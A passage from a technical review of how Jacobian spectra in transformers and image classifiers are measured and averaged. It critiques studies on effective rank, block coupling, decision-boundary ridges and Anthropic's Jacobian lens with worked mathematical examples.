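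Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the steep early fall to large eigenvalues, which would amplify a few directions at the expense of the rest. The supporting correlation between a block's largest eigenvalue magnitude and the effective rank is weak (−0.33, p = 0.06).

### Removing the non-normal part

To find out what causes the low rank, they altered the mean Jacobians. They wrote each one in Schur form, multiplied N by a factor c while keeping Q and Λ fixed, and recomputed the product of all blocks. Setting c = 1 gives the trained model's matrices, and c = 0 gives normal matrices with the same eigenvalues.

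Two further experiments served as controls. One replaced N with a random matrix of the same size. The other kept Λ and N but gave each block a random Q, which preserves the block's singular values but randomizes how its directions relate to those of other blocks. The table gives the end-to-end effective ranks.

| Model | N removed | Trained | N doubled | N replaced by random matrix | Random Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
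| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 | 16.5 |
| OLMo | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349 | 305 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – | – |

Removing N raises the effective rank about sixfold in all three trained models but barely changes it in the untrained OLMo model. Doing the same to R and then adding the identity back gives similar ratios, between 5.6 and 7.7. These results show that non-normality contributes to the low rank.

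Without N, OLMo's effective rank is 314, close to the untrained value of 326, but Llama's and Gemma's are still only about 45 and 39. Fernando and Guitchounts' conclusion that removing N "largely dissolves the bottleneck" therefore fits OLMo but not the other two models. In Llama and Gemma, normal matrices with the trained eigenvalues are enough to produce most of the fall in effective rank.

Setting N to zero also reduces the matrices' norm. With a Henrici departure of 0.91, N accounts for 83% of the sum of squared singular values, so removing it takes away most of an early block's average gain along with its non-normality. Replacing N with a random matrix keeps the norm the same, and this control shows that norm alone doesn't produce the low rank. But the paper wrongly describes the control as preserving the eigenvalues. Adding a dense random matrix moves them, so the control changes both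 the eigenvalues and the non-normal part, which the experiment was meant to separate.

A matrix also has more than one Schur form, because the eigenvalues can appear on the diagonal in any order, and each order generally gives a different Q and N. For the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 2), removing N leaves a matrix that doubles the second coordinate if the eigenvalue 1 comes first, but one that doubles vectors along (3, 1) if 2 comes first. The results for c = 0 therefore depend partly on the order the software used, and repeating the experiment with other orders would show by how much.

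The most informative of these experiments is the random-Q control, which makes the directions of different blocks unrelated. In Llama, the effective rank stays low under this control, at 16.5, so the spectra of the individual blocks explain most of the fall in rank. In OLMo, it rises to 305, so the low rank of the unmodified model depends on how the directions of different blocks align.

Another of their measurements, forward alignment, is consistent with this difference. It compares the leading output directions of one block with the leading input directions of the next. For J, it is 0.016 in Llama, exactly the chance level for unrelated directions, and twice that level in trained OLMo. For R, it is 1.2 times the chance level in Llama and 3.8 times in OLMo, with a peak of 0.09 to 0.15 in blocks 6 to 14. The peak is low on a scale that runs to 1, but a small alignment between consecutive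 blocks can add up over 32 blocks.

### Maps fitted to hidden states

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead collected the hidden states before and after each layer for 2,000 text sequences and fitted the matrix that best predicts the states after the layer from those before it. They did this for GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and RoBERTa, an encoder (a model that reads text in both directions instead of generating it).

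A fitted matrix of this kind describes how outputs differ between states that occur in the data, which may be far apart, whereas a Jacobian describes the response to a tiny change at one state. The two can therefore be very different. For example, a straight line fitted to x + 0.1 sin(100x) between −1 and 1 has a slope of about 1, while the function's derivative ranges from −9 to 11.

In GPT-2, whose width is 768, the effective rank of the fitted matrices is between 683 and 740 in the first three layers, drops to 323 in the fourth, and then rises steadily to 756 in the last. Fu and colleagues interpret this as compression followed by expansion and regard it as typical of models that generate text. The pattern is much weaker in the other two text-generating models. Llama's rank declines gradually, and the DeepSeek model's rank stays high, with only mild compression. RoBERTa's rank stays high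 throughout.

"Effective rank" here instead means the number of singular values above a cutoff, set at 0.00001 times the largest. For GPT-2's fourth layer, this count rises from 64 to 507 as the cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.00000001. It also depends on the fitting method. In one comparison, adding a small penalty on large entries raised the effective rank from 43.9 to 86.8. Both matrices fit the data about equally well, with very small errors, so the data don't determine the rank.

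The low values in the middle layers could have a simpler explanation. The fitting method can only assign a response to directions in which the input states vary, so the rank of the fitted matrix can't exceed that of the states. If GPT-2's hidden states occupy fewer directions in the fourth layer, the fitted matrix will have a lower rank there, however the layer responds to small changes in its input.

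Fernando and Guitchounts's U-shaped condition numbers and the rank pattern in *CAST* suggest opposite things about the middle layers, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe the two as similar. The condition number is lowest in those layers, where singular values are most even, but the rank in *CAST* is also lowest there, which Fu and colleagues treat as the greatest compression. Golden's detached Jacobians give more support to Fernando and Guitchounts's overall claim of progressive narrowing, because their stable rank also falls towards 1 with depth, though those matrices don't measure sensitivity.

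### Coupling between blocks

Aubry and colleagues asked whether different blocks use the same directions. They worked with residual Jacobians, computed in context, for prompts from six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. To compare block l with block l′, they take the K leading input and output directions of block l′ and form the K × K matrix

A = U′ᵀ R V′

where R is the residual Jacobian of block l, and the columns of V′ and U′ are the leading input and output directions of block l′. If the two blocks share their directions in the same order, R maps each column of V′ to the matching column of U′, multiplied by R's own singular value. A is then diagonal and holds the K largest singular values of R. If the directions are unrelated, A is close to zero everywhere.

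In trained models, A has a visible diagonal and small entries elsewhere for many pairs of blocks, while in untrained models this happens only when a block is compared with itself. The researchers call this transformer block coupling. They also found coupling between Jacobians at different tokens. It was strong when each Jacobian related a token to itself and less consistent when each related one token to another.

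In two Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling was low early in training and kept rising until the final checkpoint, becoming strongest between neighbouring blocks.

Their coupling score is

1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

where s₁ to s_K are the K largest singular values of R, S is the diagonal matrix that holds them, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Averaged over pairs of blocks, with K set to a tenth of the model's width, the score correlates strongly with a model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a former public ranking. Aubry and colleagues report an R² of 0.8 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁹. The correlation is stronger than those for parameter count, depth or width.

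The score has a flaw that clouds this result. Perfect coupling gives a score of 1, but unrelated directions don't give 0. When A is close to zero, the formula gives

1 − √(s₁² + … + s_K²) / (s₁ + … + s_K)

which depends on the shape of the spectrum. With ten equal singular values, it is 0.68. With 410, a tenth of Llama's width, it is 0.95. With one dominant singular value, it is close to 0. A model with a flatter leading spectrum can therefore score higher than another without any coupling at all. Scoring the same Jacobians after random rotations would show how much of the correlation comes from the shape of the spectrum. The plots of A itself don't have this problem, so the evidence that coupling exists is sounder than the evidence that it goes with better performance.

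The p-value also assumes that the models are independent. An R² of 0.8 with that p-value implies about 26 models, but many of the models in the study come from the same few families. Length of training could be another common cause, since coupling and benchmark scores both rise during training. The same applies to three small vision transformers that Aubry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Coupling predicts their accuracy very well (R² = 0.93), but the data points are checkpoints from just those three training runs.

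Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling explains why token vectors grow exponentially with depth. They treat the output of a block as (I + R)x, where x is the token's vector, and assume that all blocks share one set of directions for both input and output. Each block would then multiply the vector's component along a given direction by 1 plus a singular value.

Neither step holds for models like Llama. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the leading input and output directions of R overlap by less than 0.20. The output of normalisation also doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, so the Jacobian of the attention half, for a token's effect on itself, maps the vector x to zero. (I + R)x would therefore imply that attention adds nothing to the stream, which is wrong.

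### Two kinds of alignment

The two studies seem to disagree because they compare different directions. Aubry and colleagues measure coupling, which compares neighbouring blocks' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other, and find that the blocks share their leading directions. Fernando and Guitchounts find almost no forward alignment, which is the match between the output directions of one block and the input directions of the next.

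A simple model, constructed here for illustration, has complete coupling and no forward alignment. Let u and v be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let every block have the Jacobian

J = I + s·uvᵀ

All blocks respond only to changes along the same direction v, and their responses all point along the same direction u, so their coupling is perfect. But the forward alignment of R is zero, because no block responds to changes along u, the direction of the previous block's response.

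The responses in this model add up instead of compounding. Because v and u are perpendicular, multiplying L such blocks gives I + Ls·uvᵀ. With s = 0.2 and 32 blocks, a change along v grows about 6.5-fold. If each block wrote in the direction it reads, the change would grow by a factor of 1.2³², or about 340. All the eigenvalues of J are 1, so removing N would leave the identity, which amplifies nothing.

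When coupling is perfect, forward alignment must equal self-alignment, because the next block has the same input directions as the current one. Comparing the two alignments would test the coupling and connect the two studies. For R in Llama, the average forward alignment is 0.019 and the self-alignment is somewhere below 0.20. If self-alignment is well above 0.019 in some blocks, the coupling there can't be complete. The comparison should use Jacobians computed in context, since Aubry and colleagues kept the context and Fernando and Guitchounts removed it.

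### Amplification during training

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tracked amplification through training in the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, which have 6 and 12 layers. He used eight prompts with contexts of 16 tokens and estimated the largest singular value of each block's whole-sequence Jacobian by power iteration. He then subtracted the logarithm of the stream's growth from the logarithm of this value to find how much faster the most amplified change grows than the stream does.

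Training raises this relative exponent, averaged over blocks, from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. After allowing for the growth of the stream, a typical block in the larger model therefore stretches the most amplified change by a factor of about 1.8 before training and almost 9 afterwards. Before training, the exponent falls steadily with depth. Early in training it briefly drops further in the deepest layers of the smaller model, then rises in every layer.

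The cumulative Jacobian changes much less. Its finite-time Lyapunov exponent, uncorrected for the stream's growth, rises from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger, so the larger model's greatest amplification across all 12 layers rises from about 220-fold to about 1,050-fold. The product of the single-block spectral norms after training, an upper bound on how much the whole network can amplify any change, exceeds 10¹³.

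Farid summarises this gap with a coherence ratio, which is the logarithm of the largest cumulative singular value divided by the sum of the logarithms of each block's largest singular value. The ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.36 in one model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the other. Farid concludes that the most amplified directions of consecutive layers become less aligned during training.

Either less alignment between blocks or steeper spectra could lower the coherence. If a block's singular values are all equal, it amplifies every direction equally, and the coherence is 1 however the blocks are oriented. As a few singular values become larger than the rest, coherence falls unless each block's most amplified output direction aligns with the input direction that the next block amplifies most.

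In the model with J = I + s·uvᵀ and 12 blocks, coherence falls from 0.30 at s = 2 to 0.17 at s = 10, although the directions don't change and the coupling is perfect in both cases. Farid's falling coherence is therefore compatible with the rising coupling that Aubry and colleagues found in larger Pythia models. Applying Fernando and Guitchounts' random-Q control to the Pythia checkpoints would help separate the two explanations, because it keeps each block's singular values and changes only how the blocks' directions fit together.

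## How much does the spectrum change from one input to another?

Most published spectra of trained models are averages or medians over many inputs. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to see how much the individual spectra can differ. Its Jacobian is

J = W₂ D(x) W₁

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active at the input x and a 0 for each inactive one. Suppose the units use ReLU, W₁ is the identity, and W₂ has 3 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The input (1, −1) activates only the first unit, and the singular values are 3 and 0. The input (−1, 1) activates only the second, and they are 0.2 and 0. The weights are the same in both cases, but the mean-square gain falls from 4.5 to 0.02.

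The effective rank is 1 at both inputs, so it does not reflect this change. The singular values can also stay the same when the Jacobian changes. If both diagonal entries of W₂ were 3, the singular values would be 3 and 0 at both inputs, even though the network would respond only to the first coordinate at one input and only to the second at the other. Comparing inputs therefore requires the singular directions as well as the singular values.

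Many inputs have the same Jacobian in this network. For example, (5, −2) activates the same unit as (1, −1), so it has the same Jacobian. Any ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units stay active, and its Jacobian jumps at the border between two regions. A transformer block with smooth activation functions has no such jumps, but its Jacobian still varies with neuron activity, attention weights and normalisation.

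### Image classifiers on and off their training data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how the Jacobian of an image classifier changes as the input moves towards and away from real images. They trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of width 200 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 128 times. They moved the input along ellipses and averaged the results over the trained networks. Some ellipses passed through three training images of different digits, and some through three images of the same digit. Others ran through random parts of the input space, far from any image.

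They measured the norm of the Jacobian from the pixels to the ten class probabilities, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm dropped sharply near each training image and rose in between, more so between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. It stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses.

Some of this drop comes from the last step of the network rather than from its layers. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. When one class has nearly all the probability, small changes to the scores barely move the probabilities. Novak and colleagues derive an approximation for the norm with n classes:

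‖J‖ ≈ √M · (1 − p) · √(n²p² + n − 2) / (n − 1)

Here p is the probability of the correct class, and M is the average squared size of one score's derivative. If M is the same everywhere and the other classes share the remaining probability equally, the Jacobian norm for ten classes is 0.32√M at p = 0.5 and 0.0012√M at p = 0.999. Higher confidence alone can therefore reduce the norm by a factor of about 280, even if every layer responds to small changes in the same way.

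Novak and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't involve the softmax. They counted how often the set of active units changed along each ellipse, and these changes also became rarer near the training images. This shows that the hidden layers behave differently there, but the count only reflects how often the Jacobian of the scores changes. It doesn't measure the size of the singular values, so it can't show how much of the drop in the norm came from the layers.

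Novak and colleagues found that the test images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The softmax also explains these low norms, because it makes the norm small when the network is confident, even if the predicted class is wrong.

Their best-known result compares networks rather than inputs. They examined 2,160 networks that differed in width, depth, activation function and training method, all of which classified the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. Networks with a lower Jacobian norm, averaged over test images, tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy (the generalisation gap). Training on random labels raised both the norm and the gap, and data augmentation (adding shifted and flipped copies of images) lowered both. The Jacobian norm of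 the probabilities predicted test performance better than that of the scores.

This correlation has exceptions. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) reports small Jacobian norms together with large generalisation gaps in experiments that penalised the Jacobian during training. It attributes this to the Jacobian at the sampled points no longer reliably indicating the network's greatest sensitivity at any input.

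### Ridges at decision boundaries

*Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) maps the largest singular value over the input space and reports it as a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. The Jacobian runs from the input to the last hidden layer, so it excludes the softmax.

In their simplest task, networks with tanh units classified points in the plane as inside or outside a closed curve. The experiment used 40,000 points, and all the networks reached at least 98% accuracy. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent formed a ridge along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The most amplified input direction pointed across the ridge. This makes sense because the output has to move from one class's target value to the other's over a short distance.

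The greatest amplification on the ridge levelled off as the researchers added layers. They explain that the network needs only enough amplification to separate neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary. The second singular value kept shrinking exponentially with depth, so the spectrum became steeper even after the largest value stopped growing.

The ridges faded as the networks became wider. A wide network can spread the inputs over so many hidden units that an output layer can separate the classes even if the hidden weights are trained very little. Storm and colleagues tested this by leaving the weights of two hidden layers random and training only the output layer. The error fell as width increased, although full training still did better. The fading also agrees with the theory of untrained networks, in which the spectrum of a very wide network hardly depends on the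 input.

On MNIST, they trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units to 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were small or negative for typical digits and larger for images between the clusters of different digits. Test images with larger exponents had a higher error rate, and an ensemble of ten networks gave more uncertain predictions for them. The exponent also rose and then fell as a 9 was gradually altered until the network classified it as a 4. This evidence for ridges is less direct than in the plane, because the researchers inferred where the boundaries were from errors and uncertainty.

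Later work found these ridges in some settings but not all. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, studied networks whose state changes continuously with depth, following a differential equation. One such network, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, developed a ridge at the class boundary. Penalising exponents far from zero in the early part of the computation suppressed the ridge, so a classifier can have a boundary without a pronounced ridge.

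Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when a ridge should appear. They took two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points with the same spread. Let r be the distance from the boundary, and let α be the distance between the clouds' centres divided by the variance of each cloud. The best possible classifier gives one class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), which changes with r at the rate

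(α/4) / cosh²(αr/2)

This rate peaks at the boundary. In their experiment α was 2, which gives a rate of 0.5 at the boundary and 0.035 two units away. But the score that produces this probability is αr, which changes at the same rate everywhere. A classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, learns this score in the ideal case, so its scores have no ridge. If training instead minimises the squared error between the score and a target of 1 or −1, the ideal score is tanh(αr/2), which does have a ridge. Storm and colleagues used squared error in their two-dimensional task.

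With three classes, sensitivity can even be low on the boundary. Panahi and colleagues consider three Gaussian clouds centred on the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If this shared probability is below about 0.379, the largest singular value of the probabilities' Jacobian is lower on the boundary than just beside it. In a small trained network, the largest singular value had a minimum at a boundary point where the shared probability was 0.35 and a maximum at one where it was 0.40, as the theory predicts.

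Hidden layers are harder to predict because they may amplify changes that don't affect the output. In a constructed example, the amplification relevant to the output falls from 1 on the boundary to 0.42 one unit away, while the hidden layer's total amplification rises from 1.01 to 2.04. Panahi and colleagues also trained a small network on the crescents task with cross-entropy, and about 19% of 4,813 test points had a larger hidden-layer singular value than the nearest point on the boundary. A ridge along the boundary was therefore common but not universal.

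A language model's blocks are also hidden layers, and the model is normally trained with cross-entropy. A high spectral norm at one input is therefore weak evidence that the model is close to changing its prediction for that input.

### Spectra from four language models

Ostrow and colleagues measured individual Jacobians over a much wider range of text than most studies of language models have used. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. The text came from 16 datasets, with six prompts from each:

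- Wikipedia articles in English, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili
- Python, JavaScript and SQL code
- mathematical web pages and school mathematics problems with solutions
- dialogues, news articles, poems, contract clauses and recipes

The 768 Jacobians for each model come from eight token positions in each of the 96 prompts. Each Jacobian describes how a small change to the middle block's output at one token changes the last block's output at the next token.

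To compare the singular values, they took the logarithms of the 100 largest, normalised them, and used principal component analysis to plot every Jacobian as a point in a plane. The points are spread out in each model, so the spectrum varies between inputs. Another plot shows the average spectrum with a band one standard deviation wide. They don't quantify the spread or report separate results for languages, code and prose. The plots use the same colour for all individual Jacobians, so readers can't see whether these types of input differ.

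The choice of Jacobian probably makes this spread larger than it would be for a single block acting on a single token. A change to one token's vector can reach the next token only through attention. If the next token's attention weight on the changed one were zero in every later block, the whole Jacobian would be zero. If a single attention head connected them, with a weight of 0.4 in one passage and 0.1 in another, and everything else were equal, all the singular values would be four times larger in the first passage. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole spectrum without changing its shape. The normalisation determines whether the shift contributes to the plotted cloud. Scaling each Jacobian separately could remove it, but standardising each singular value across all the Jacobians would not.

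Ostrow and colleagues also compared singular directions. For each Jacobian, they took the space spanned by its 100 leading input directions and measured its distance from the corresponding space of every other Jacobian. They did the same for the output directions. The distance is

√(2 Σ sin² θₖ)

where the 100 angles θₖ describe how far one space is tilted away from the other. It is 0 for identical spaces and about 14.1 for perpendicular ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose width is 3,072, two randomly chosen spaces would be about 13.9 apart. If two spaces shared half their directions and the other halves were perpendicular, the distance would still be 10. Moderately large distances are therefore compatible with a good deal of sharing.

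The projected spaces also form a spread-out cloud, but the distance between them can exaggerate how much the response changes. It gives the hundredth direction as much weight as the first, despite its much smaller singular value. The spectra roughly follow a power law, so neighbouring singular values around the hundredth are almost equal. A slight change in the Jacobian can then replace one of the top 100 directions with another, which increases the distance with little effect on how the model responds. Weighting the directions by their singular values, or repeating the comparison with the top 10, would show how much this matters.

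Other measurements suggest more stability. For example, Aubry and colleagues found coupling between Jacobians at different tokens, although the coupling was less consistent for Jacobians that relate one token to another, the kind that Ostrow and colleagues measured.

*Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) reports that the overall shape of the spectrum is nearly the same for 30 prompts on subjects including physics, economics and everyday life. It used Jacobians of the step from layer 10 to layer 11 of Pythia-410M, each covering many tokens at once, and converted each spectrum into a distribution of rates at which disturbances fade. With 28 tokens of width 1,024, such a Jacobian has up to 28,672 singular values, so their overall distribution could easily look the same for two prompts even if the few largest differed several-fold. The skip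 connection also adds the same identity matrix to the Jacobian for every prompt, which makes the spectra more alike when the layer's own response is weak. The result shows that the overall distribution is stable, but it isn't strong evidence that the leading singular values or their directions are.

### Tokens, prompts and kinds of text

Spectra in a collection of Jacobians can differ between tokens in the same prompt, between prompts, and between kinds of prompt. One prompt can have larger singular values than another throughout, for example because of its topic, and prompts of one kind, such as Python code, can differ on average from those of another.

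Fernando and Guitchounts can't separate these sources with their 1,000 Jacobians per block, because each one comes from a different passage and all the passages are Wikipedia text.

The data of Ostrow and colleagues can in principle separate all three sources, because they have several tokens per prompt, several prompts per dataset and several datasets. The following derivation uses standard analysis of variance. Take one number from each Jacobian, such as the logarithm of its spectral norm, and write it as an overall mean plus an effect of the dataset, an effect of the prompt and an effect of the token. If the variances of these effects are D, P and T, then on average:

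- the variance among the eight tokens of a prompt is T
- the variance among the six prompt averages of a dataset is P + T/8
- the variance among the 16 dataset averages is D + P/6 + T/48

One can therefore estimate T first, then P, then D. Suppose that T is 0.24, P is 0.06 and the kind of text has no effect, so D is 0. The dataset averages would still have a variance of 0.015, which corresponds to typical differences of about 13% from the overall average. Without the corrections, a researcher could mistake these for differences between kinds of text.

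The three variance estimates differ greatly in precision. The table gives the relative standard error of each listed variance, assuming the effects are independent and normally distributed.

| Variance among | Degrees of freedom | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| tokens within a prompt | 672 | 5% |
| prompt averages within a dataset | 80 | 16% |
| dataset averages | 15 | 37% |

Subtracting the corrections makes the relative errors of P and D even larger. Tokens from the same passage share much of their context, so the real error for tokens is probably above 5%. Differences between tokens also include effects of position. For example, the first token had the largest singular values in Golden's detached Jacobians for every model tested on the "bridge out of Marin" text, although those matrices don't measure sensitivity.

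A similar analysis works for the singular directions. Among the 768 Jacobians of one model, 2,688 pairs come from the same prompt, 15,360 from different prompts in the same dataset, and 276,480 from different datasets. If the average distance is about the same in all three groups, most of the variation is between tokens. If it is clearly larger for pairs from different datasets than for pairs from different prompts in the same dataset, the kind of text matters. Ostrow and colleagues already calculated the distances for all these pairs, so the comparison would need no new Jacobians.

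It is easier to estimate how much spectra vary between datasets in general than to say something reliable about a particular kind of text. A comparison between code and English prose would rest on 18 code prompts from three datasets, each in a different programming language, and those languages may differ from each other. Each human language other than English has a single dataset with six prompts. The text for all six languages comes from Wikipedia, but the articles cover different topics. The researchers also cut every text to 57 tokens, and models usually split Swahili into more tokens per word than English. The Swahili passages therefore tend to contain fewer words, and the next token is more often another piece of the same word. Any difference between the English and Swahili spectra could reflect how the model splits the text rather than how it processes the language.

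## What is lost when Jacobians are averaged over inputs?

Averaging many Jacobians entry by entry gives researchers a single matrix to study, the mean Jacobian. Fernando and Guitchounts computed its eigenvalues and singular directions. However, its singular values can differ from those of every Jacobian in the average.

Suppose a layer has the Jacobian diag(4, 0.25) at one input and diag(0.25, 4) at another. At the first input, it stretches changes in the first coordinate fourfold and shrinks changes in the second to a quarter. At the second input, it does the reverse. Both matrices have singular values 4 and 0.25 and a condition number of 16. Their mean is diag(2.125, 2.125), which has the singular value 2.125 twice and a condition number of 1. A layer with this mean as its Jacobian would stretch every change equally, which the actual layer doesn't do at either input.

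Ostrow and colleagues give a general version of this example. They keep the input and output directions fixed, let the singular values fall exponentially, and assign them to the directions in a new random order for each input. Every Jacobian then has the same steep spectrum, but the spectrum of the mean Jacobian becomes flat as the number of inputs grows. With 100 singular values that fall from 0.905 to 0.000045, each about 10% below the last, all the singular values of the mean Jacobian approach 0.095.

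Averaging can also hide a direction completely. In another of their examples, every Jacobian amplifies two directions by the same factor s, but the response along the second direction changes sign between contexts and cancels in the average. The mean Jacobian has singular values s and 0, as if the model did not respond to the second direction, although it responds strongly in every context.

### Three average spectra

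An "average spectrum" can mean at least three things:

- The mean of the spectra averages the largest singular values of all the Jacobians, then the second largest, and so on.
- The spectrum of the mean averages the matrices first and then decomposes the result.
- The root-mean-square spectrum averages the matrices JᵀJ and takes the square roots of the eigenvalues. Because the squared length of Jv is vᵀJᵀJv, this average gives the mean squared gain along any input direction v.

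The table compares them for three pairs of Jacobians, constructed here so that every matrix has singular values 4 and 0.25.

| How the two Jacobians differ | Mean of the spectra | Spectrum of the mean | Root-mean-square spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two input directions exchange gains, as in diag(4, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 4) | 4, 0.25 | 2.125, 2.125 | 2.83, 2.83 |
| The strong response changes sign, as in diag(4, 0.25) and diag(−4, 0.25) | 4, 0.25 | 0.25, 0 | 4, 0.25 |
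| The two output directions change places | 4, 0.25 | 2.83, 0 | 4, 0.25 |

The mean of the spectra is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on directions. The root-mean-square spectrum depends on input directions but not on signs or output directions, so only the exchange of gains changes it. All three differences affect the mean Jacobian, but its spectrum alone isn't enough to identify which occurred.

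Ostrow and colleagues note that the squared length of the mean response to a direction v is the average of the dot product J_c v · J_c′v over independently drawn contexts c and c′. If different contexts send v in unrelated directions, these products average to about zero. The average of JᵀJ instead pairs each context with itself, so every term is a squared length and nothing cancels. The mean Jacobian therefore never amplifies a direction by more than the root-mean-square gain along that direction.

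Summing over all directions gives an exact rule, derived here from the definition of variance. The average mean-square gain of the individual Jacobians equals the mean-square gain of the mean Jacobian plus the average mean-square gain of the deviations from it. For diag(4, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 4), this is 8.0 = 4.5 + 3.5, so the mean accounts for 56% of the total. Reporting this share alongside a mean Jacobian would show readers how much the mean leaves out. The baseline for the share is 1/N rather than zero, because N unrelated Jacobians would give roughly 1/N.

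For a block with a skip connection, averaging also biases the Jacobian towards the identity. Suppose the residual branch's Jacobian R has a mean-square gain of 1 at every input, but its entries are unrelated between inputs and average to zero. Each block Jacobian I + R then has a mean-square gain of about 2, while the mean Jacobian over 1,000 inputs has a gain of about 1.001, so the block appears to do almost nothing.

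The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Suppose two successive blocks both have the Jacobian diag(4, 0.25) at one input and diag(0.25, 4) at another. Their cumulative Jacobians average to 8.03 times the identity, but multiplying their mean Jacobians gives only 4.52 times the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied mean Jacobians in their experiment on removing the non-normal part, so the effective ranks they found may not be those of any actual forward pass.

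### From a mean Jacobian to a list of words

The best-known use of a mean Jacobian is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the lens finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. It works as follows:

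1. Run the model on ordinary text. For each token t, take the Jacobian from its vector at layer ℓ to the final-layer vector of the same token, and do the same for every later token.
2. Average all these matrices over texts and pairs of tokens. The result is a single D × D matrix, J_ℓ.
3. To read a hidden state h from any new text, compute J_ℓ h.
4. Apply the model's final normalisation and multiply by its output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score.
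5. Sort the tokens by score.

Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens, an older method that reads a hidden state as if it were in the final layer. This works well late in the network but often produces nonsense in earlier layers, where the model represents the same concept along different directions than in the final layer. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two methods in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on a single prompt that begins "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens lists "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

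The final normalisation removes the overall scale of J_ℓ h, so averaging affects the ranking by shrinking some directions more than others, not by making the whole matrix smaller. The lens also multiplies the whole hidden state by J_ℓ, although a Jacobian describes only small changes. A linear approximation to the final state would also need a constant term, which the lens doesn't have.

The lens can be fitted without computing any individual Jacobian. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis, explains that one backward pass for each output coordinate, started from all target tokens at once, gives one row of the average for every earlier layer. This saves a great deal of computation, but it leaves the stored lens with no record of how much the individual Jacobians varied.

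The average Jacobian settles after relatively few texts. *J-Space* reports that a usable lens needs roughly 100 texts and improves modestly with up to 1,000, while *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that 10 texts of 128 tokens seem to work well. The error of a mean falls with the number of samples even if the samples differ greatly, so a stable mean isn't evidence that the Jacobians are alike.

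### Do the averaged directions affect particular prompts?

Multiplying the output matrix by J_ℓ gives one direction in the hidden state for each token. Since J_ℓ comes from unrelated text, these directions might have no effect on a particular prompt. Anthropic tested this by changing hidden states. According to *J-Space*, the researchers measured how much of the state lay along the directions for two words, swapped the two amounts, and left everything outside the plane of those directions unchanged.

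For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changes Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer, so the edit must have altered an intermediate step. In another experiment, "France" was replaced with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency, and Claude gave the answer for China each time.

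The success rate was much lower in the systematic version. *J-Space* reports 76 correct redirections in 192 trials (40%), and 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. This is still strong evidence that the directions matter, because an irrelevant edit would hardly ever produce the specific answer that fits the new country. One possible reason for the failures is that the Jacobian on those prompts differed from the mean. Comparing the two matrices on successful and failed trials would test this.

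Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage had a more selective effect. Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must therefore also represent the language outside the direction that the lens associates with the word "Spanish". Averaging may be part of the reason, because choosing the next Spanish word requires different changes to the output in different sentences, and a mean over contexts would tend to cancel them. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the information could also lie in directions that correspond to no single word.

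The patterns identified by the lens account for less than a tenth of the activity in the hidden states. Yet when Anthropic removed the most active ones throughout a text, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while the model could still speak fluently and answer multiple-choice questions. Ostrow and colleagues prove that these findings are compatible. In their example, the mean Jacobian selects a single direction. Changing how much the hidden states vary along that direction can bring its share of the total variation arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 without changing any Jacobian.

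### Three factors in the lens's gain

To explain which directions survive the averaging, Ostrow and colleagues split the lens's gain along a direction into three factors. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from a token's vector at layer ℓ to the final vector τ tokens later, in context c. Averaging K over the lags τ gives one matrix G(c) for each context, and averaging G(c) over contexts gives the lens matrix J. For an input direction v of length 1, they define:

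- the magnitude, a, as the average length of K(c, τ)v over all contexts and lags
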